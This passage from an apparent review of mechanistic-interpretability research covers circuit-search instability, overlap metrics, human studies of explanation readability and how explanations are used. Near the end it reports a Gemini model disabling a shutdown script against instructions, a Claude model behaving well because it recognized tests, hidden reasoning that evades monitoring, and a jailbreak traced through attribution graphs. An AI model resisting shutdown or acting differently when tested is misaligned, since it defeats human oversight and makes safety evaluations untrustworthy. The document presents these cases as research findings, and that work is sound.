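Some of the variation comes from the choice of test sentences. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated every edge's exact effect on each sentence for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and found that the effect varied widely between sentences. Suppose an edge has an effect of 1 on half of all sentences and 0 on the rest. Its true average is 0.5, so it should pass a cutoff of 0.4. But in a random sample of four sentences, there is a 31% chance that at most one shows the effect, in which case the search drops the edge. EAP also adds its own estimation errors. The researchers found that resampling the data, rewording the prompts or changing the settings could produce very different circuits, and they recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuit changes.

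Arbitrary choices in how an algorithm is run can also change the circuit it finds. When Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC tested the heads in each layer, the resulting circuits averaged 353 edges but shared only 174. When they changed only the names in the sentences, EAP returned different circuits.

Low overlap between circuits can also result from a difference in size. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned the same attribution graph with three pairs of thresholds and got graphs of 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges. Each smaller graph lies entirely inside the larger ones, so the overlap between any two is the ratio of their sizes, which ranged from 2.5% (625 / 25,478) to 27%. The "consensus" circuit, made of edges that survive all three settings, is therefore the smallest graph. It keeps the edges that are most robust to the choice of threshold, but it omits about 6,200 edges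 that appeared in only one or two of the graphs and carried 45% of the influence.

Overlap can also be misleadingly high. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step in short logic proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared a dense model with one in which training held 75% of the weights at zero. For each model, they picked the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit. The two lists had an average overlap of 0.666, equivalent to eight heads in common.

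But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by the heads' order in the model, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons. For groups of connections, the overlap was 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected from a random baseline. The two models were trained separately and may have different circuits, so the result does not show that either model has several.

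Repeated searches of the same model gave an overlap of 0.78–0.80 for groups of connections. In the sparse model, random selections of the same size gave 0.75–0.77, so the agreement there was only slightly better than chance. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report their tie-breaking rule and a random baseline with any overlap score.

### Evidence for real redundancy

Chen and colleagues believe their alternative sets are all active during normal operation, unlike backup heads that take over after damage. Their ablations make this doubtful for sets A and B. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, so the model should still do the task if B is a separate working mechanism, but its accuracy falls to 46.2%. Either B depends on the 96 edges it shares with A, or it works only when much of the rest of the model is off. Zeroing more than a thousand edges may also damage the model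 more generally, which would hide a real second mechanism.

A clearer test would be to remove the circuits separately and then together. If each circuit can produce the behaviour by itself, removing one should do little harm and removing both should stop the behaviour. The name movers and backup heads in GPT-2 small come close to this pattern. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also calls for removing circuits together (joint ablation), because its results directly support the claims that searches are unstable and circuits are interchangeable, but don't settle whether the model has independent mechanisms.

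Comparing the nodes of A and B instead of their edges doesn't settle the question either. Their nodes overlap by 64.2%, far more than their edges, but this is weak evidence that they share the same components with different wiring. Each set includes around 70% of all the nodes, and random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 54%.

Requiring a closer match to the full model makes searches find more similar circuits. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with a score based only on the right and wrong names, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4%, compared with 34% when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Much of the variety therefore comes from scoring circuits only on the right and wrong names. Adversarial ablation would be a harder test of sets A and B, because each set would have to keep working while an adversary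 switched parts of the other back on.

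## Whether smaller explanations are easier to understand, and how much they can leave out

When several circuits can do the same task, researchers often prefer the smallest because they assume it is the easiest to understand, but they seldom check this with readers. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argued that nobody can measure interpretability directly. A designer can change the size of an explanation, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a smaller one helps people with tasks such as predicting a model's output or spotting its mistakes.

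### What researchers measure instead

Most circuit studies report the number of nodes or edges, but that number depends on what counts as a node. Wang's circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels, so the circuit has 1,664 nodes if every channel counts as one. Leo Gao makes a similar comparison in the forum post *an ambitious vision for interpretability* to show how much simpler the circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse models are. Some of those circuits need only about half a dozen channels and neurons.

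Counting nodes and edges also leaves out how they are connected. Ten edges that all lead into one node are easier to follow than ten edges in a row, so path length can be a better measure of readability than the total number of edges. But a method can shorten paths by merging steps that the model performs separately, as cross-layer transcoders sometimes do.

Automated scores test whether a language model can use a feature's description to predict when that feature is active. They cover one feature at a time, so a graph of well-described features can still be incomprehensible as a whole. The language model may also predict well without the description. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass an explanation and still agree closely with the model they are predicting. For example, if a language model is right 88% of the time with an explanation and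 85% without one, the explanation has added only 3 percentage points.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports this kind of gain. Its explanations named the parts of a text that most influenced a model's answer, and a language model used them to predict answers to altered questions. Naming the single most influential sentence helped more than combining sentences with word-level detail. Rewriting the explanation in more fluent prose made very little difference. The result favours short explanations, but these covered only the model's input, not its internal steps.

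Researchers sometimes report how long they took to explain a circuit. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of their sparse circuits. Hendrycks and Hiscott note in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's researchers needed months for a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Working time depends on the researchers' skill, tools and choice of task, as well as on how easy the circuit is to understand. The researchers who find a circuit also usually decide whether they have understood it.

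### Predicting behaviour from a circuit

A more direct test would be to give a labelled circuit to people who had no part in finding it and ask them to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. No published study seems to have done this, with either people or language models as the readers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has a suitable design, although it covers only explanations models write about themselves. In that study, people and language models predict a model's behaviour in two phases, to show whether the explanation improved their predictions.

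The closest work on circuits tests whether AI agents can explain them. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow short programs, so the agents' explanations could be compared with the correct ones. An agent received the circuit and five input-output examples. It then ran experiments on each component, described what the component did, and worked out what task the whole circuit performed.

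The agent that used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest both at identifying the tasks (83% correct) and at describing individual components (0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1). These circuits had fewer than two components on average, and the largest had ten, so even a tiny circuit can have parts that are hard to describe. The 83% may overstate what the agent learned from the circuits, because it could have guessed some tasks from the examples alone.

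However, many of the agents' failures came from badly planned tests or faulty code, which reflect the agents' skill more than the circuits' readability. Khan and colleagues also tested agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, which nobody had designed in advance. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of the circuit's ten components.

Some researchers have predicted a model's behaviour from a circuit they found themselves, as Gao and colleagues did with bracket counting. This shows that a circuit can support predictions, but it doesn't show that someone who had not found the circuit could use it to make them.

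The short algorithm that usually summarizes Wang's circuit, the best-known one, indicates where GPT-2 small will make more mistakes but greatly overestimates how many. The algorithm drops the repeated name and outputs the other, so it has no answer if both names occur twice. GPT-2 small made more mistakes on such sentences but still usually preferred the right name. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found prompts on which the algorithm should fail completely but the circuit does far better than the full model. The circuit does better because of a mechanism that the algorithm leaves out.

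### Experiments with people

For *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues recruited 900 people online and showed them rules about the preferences of imaginary aliens, such as that an alien wants dairy or vegetables when it is rainy. Using aliens kept people from relying on what they already knew. Half the experiments were about food and half about medicine.

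Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check a recommendation, and decide whether the answer would change if one condition changed. The researchers varied the rules and measured how much longer people took to reach a correct answer:

| What increased | Range tested | Extra time for each one added |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in the explanation | 2 to 10 | 1.0–1.2 seconds |
| Options in the result of each line | 2 to 5 | 1.6–2.4 seconds |
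| New concepts | 1 to 5 | 5.9–6.0 seconds |
| Repetitions of a condition | 2 to 5 | 0.9–1.9 seconds |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect for both food and medicine. Lines and options each had a significant effect for only one of the two, and repetition had no significant effect for either. Going from two lines to ten added about 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24.

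Adding a node to a circuit is more like introducing a new concept than adding a line to an explanation, because the reader has to learn what the node does before following its edges. If this comparison holds, a circuit with few nodes and many edges should be easier to read than one with many nodes and few edges. Grouping features into supernodes should help most when each group represents something the reader already knows.

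Lage and colleagues also compared two ways of presenting a concept, either defining it once and then using its name, or writing it out in full each time. Naming a concept shortens the later lines, but people took 8 to 13 seconds longer with the named concepts. The researchers suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. This is weak evidence that people understand long explanations as well as short ones. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed. They analysed only 367 of the 900 participants, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. This excluded many people who might have struggled with the longer rules. No explanation had more than ten lines plus a few definitions, so the study offers little guidance on circuits with hundreds of edges.

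People took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to decide what would happen after a change than to predict the recommendation, and they made more mistakes. Researchers answer the first kind of question when they use a circuit to predict the effect of an ablation.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four larger experiments, with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple model that multiplied each property of an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results. Some people got a model that used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, while others got one that used eight properties. Half of each group could see the multipliers. The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, with one exception, so presentation was almost the only difference.

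People who saw the multipliers of the two-property model were best at predicting its output. Those who saw the multipliers of the eight-property model were worst, behind even people who saw no multipliers. This supports the idea that small explanations are easier to use, and suggests that a large one can be less helpful than no explanation.

Being able to predict the model did not help people use it well. On ordinary apartments, they followed the visible two-property model no more closely than the hidden eight-property one, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the multipliers corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

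The likely cause was information overload. When the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. People who could see the multipliers were better at correcting the mistake if they had estimated the price before seeing the model. Someone studying a circuit might similarly overlook an unusual prompt while following the diagram, though a study of apartment prices is only indirect evidence of this.

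In both studies, even the short explanations were true and complete. The aliens' preferences followed the rules exactly, and the two-property model used only two properties. A small circuit usually leaves out part of what the model does, and these experiments did not test whether people do better with a short, incomplete account or a longer, fuller one. Kulesza and colleagues came closer in an earlier experiment, which Lage and colleagues describe. They varied how much of the truth people learned about a recommendation system and found that completeness was important for forming an accurate idea of how the system worked.

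People may also fail to notice when an explanation is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) measured how long people spent on medical cases with help from an AI system. The average rose from 36.0 seconds without an explanation to 43.1 seconds with one that combined text and images. People did not take significantly longer when the explanation was wrong.

### Few parts, each simple to describe

The number of parts matters less if some parts take much longer to describe than others. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore want their components to be simple as well as few, with each involving as little computation as possible. One way to combine the two aims is to count everything a reader would have to be told:

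total length = Σ (length of the reference to a part + length of its description) + length of the corrections

The sum covers every part of the explanation, and the corrections fix whatever those parts get wrong. This follows the minimum description length principle, which favours the explanation that is shortest when the corrections for its errors are counted.

Suppose it takes 10 bits to refer to a part. An explanation with three parts that each take 200 bits to describe is 3 × (200 + 10) = 630 bits long. One with ten parts that each take 20 bits to describe is 10 × (20 + 10) = 300 bits long. If both need the same corrections, the explanation with more parts is less than half as long.

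Treating all of GPT-2 small as a single node would give a circuit with one part and perfect faithfulness, but describing that part would take all of the model's roughly 117 million parameters. Wang's circuit has a milder form of the same problem. Each head has four matrices of 768 × 64 weights, or 196,608 weights in total, so its 26 heads have about 5.1 million. Describing a head as "copies the name it attends to" is much shorter, but it leaves out everything else the head does, which then belongs in the corrections. In the weight-sparse circuit for closing strings, each of the nine edges is a single weight, so an exact description is short.

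The corrections can also be larger than they seem. In 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* pointed out that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. The rise in loss looked small, but the same rise is worse when the loss starts lower, so going from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. Gao agreed, and proposed also judging autoencoders by whether people can explain exactly when each feature is active. A better autoencoder would improve one measure without making the other worse.

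Description length only approximates the effort an explanation takes to read. Named concepts make later lines shorter, but they slowed down Lage's participants. Length also depends on what the reader already knows. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which someone who recognizes the agencies can remember as three items (CIA, FBI and NSA) instead of nine. A circuit whose nodes correspond to familiar grammatical categories has the same advantage over one whose nodes each need a paragraph of explanation.

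Hendrycks and Hiscott use a similar argument against the whole field. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times smaller. They think that if such a short explanation could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model instead. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will summarize a whole model in a paragraph, but a weaker objection to explaining one behaviour, such as closing a string or choosing a verb, because most of what the model stores is irrelevant to that behaviour.

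### Which details matter

Philosophers of science have a related dispute about mechanistic explanations, which explain something by describing its parts and how they work together. Some think leaving out detail can improve such an explanation, because doing so shows which features matter. Carl Craver and David Kaplan argue that more detail improves an explanation, but only if the detail is relevant to the particular contrast someone wants to explain.

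Circuit researchers often explain contrasts too. The logit difference in Wang's task measures how much GPT-2 prefers "Mary" to "John". A component that raises the scores of all names equally doesn't change this difference, so leaving it out makes the explanation of that preference no worse. The component would matter in explaining why the model produces a name instead of "the".

Relevance is harder to judge when two nodes cancel each other out. Someone who only wants to know why the model gave its answer may be able to ignore the pair, but someone who plans to modify the model can't, because the change might affect only one of the nodes.

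### Suggesting a hypothesis

An explanation can leave out nearly everything and still suggest a useful hypothesis, as long as someone then tests the hypothesis on the full model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a similar approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now want to judge interpretability research by whether it helps with a specific, measurable task rather than by how closely it approximates a model. When the aim is to understand something, the task can be to make a falsifiable prediction.

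By this standard, a circuit should be compared with easier ways of getting ideas. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that this instruction conflicted with the one to finish the problems. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals. Nanda and colleagues still recommend attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who can generate them easily.

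A year later, written reasoning had become a less reliable guide. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. The team had mainly worked towards a full understanding of how neural networks function. It now puts more effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and into describing models at other levels of abstraction.

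The new priorities include finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring models for misalignment that does not show up in their written output. A partial explanation can be enough to investigate a single incident if it identifies a cause that researchers can test, for example by removing it and running the scenario again. Monitoring requires a more complete explanation, because a method that recognizes only some of the mechanisms behind a behaviour will miss the others.

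Gao argues for understanding models fully. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, which often gives a misleading picture, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. The difference matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for instance when a model that is scheming acts just like one that isn't. A partial explanation could point to either possibility without giving a way to tell which is true. Gao says this is his personal opinion and not necessarily the view of OpenAI's interpretability team.

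### Editing a model

An edit has to do more than confirm a hypothesis, because changing a component also changes anything else it does. But an edit doesn't always require a circuit. Nanda and colleagues describe Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found a misalignment rate of 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well during them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations linked to this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

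Nanda and colleagues conclude that partial understanding was enough, since the researchers did not know how the model recognized a test. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years developing, did no better than this simple method. The 8% is harder to interpret because, as Nanda and colleagues warn, it is difficult to tell whether an intervention of this kind has revealed how the model really behaves or caused the behaviour as a side effect.

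Circuits can help researchers find what to change in a model. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the grouping and description of features in attribution graphs, which people had previously done by hand. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give harmful advice it would normally refuse. They could steer the model with these groups without explaining everything that happens after the prompt. Anyone using such an edit in practice would also need to check its effects on harmless requests.

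### Ruling a behaviour out

To show that a model will never do something, an explanation would have to cover every mechanism that could produce the behaviour. A high average score gives little assurance that it does, because an explanation that correctly predicts the model's output on 99.9% of prompts could still miss every case of a behaviour that occurs on one prompt in 10,000.

The strongest part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection is their argument that a compressed explanation loses unusual cases first. They say much of a model's complexity exists to handle these cases, which are often where the risks are. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warned that looking for an explanation can make people search for general patterns and overlook exceptions. Similarly, in the apartment experiments, people who could see the model's workings corrected its worst mistake less than people who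 could not. In the Chinchilla study, the nodes that researchers had identified performed worse after a slight change to the task's format, so the explanation was incomplete even for ordinary variations.

A small circuit can reveal exceptions that arise from the mechanism it describes, but not those that depend on parts it leaves out. For example, the error that OpenAI's sparse model makes on very long lists follows directly from the short explanation of how it counts brackets. The six-component graph for "her", however, did not show that other pathways could overturn the prediction.

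Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons, which they use to detect and control traits such as honesty without tracing circuits. But a description at that level leaves out even more detail, so it can't guarantee that no exceptions exist either. Their AI Frontiers essay claims that the field had produced almost nothing of value, but it dates from May 2025, before OpenAI's sparse circuits and Goodfire's adversarial tests.

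Gao's goal would come closest to ruling a behaviour out. His proposed tests include causal scrubbing and replacing a model's activations with values simulated from explanations of those activations. A full explanation should pass both without loss of performance. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers use weaker ones to measure progress. He hopes to start with a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-1 and apply what researchers learn from it to larger models.

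A commenter on Gao's post thinks people can't fully understand a model because it contains too much detail to hold in mind. The commenter argues that considering only the details relevant to one question would not be enough, because a perfect answer also requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model could invalidate it. In practice, the commenter adds, self-repair and negative heads make even a fairly robust answer hard to give. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying.

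For now, the closest thing to such a guarantee comes from the circuits that Hadad and colleagues verified mathematically, in very small image networks.
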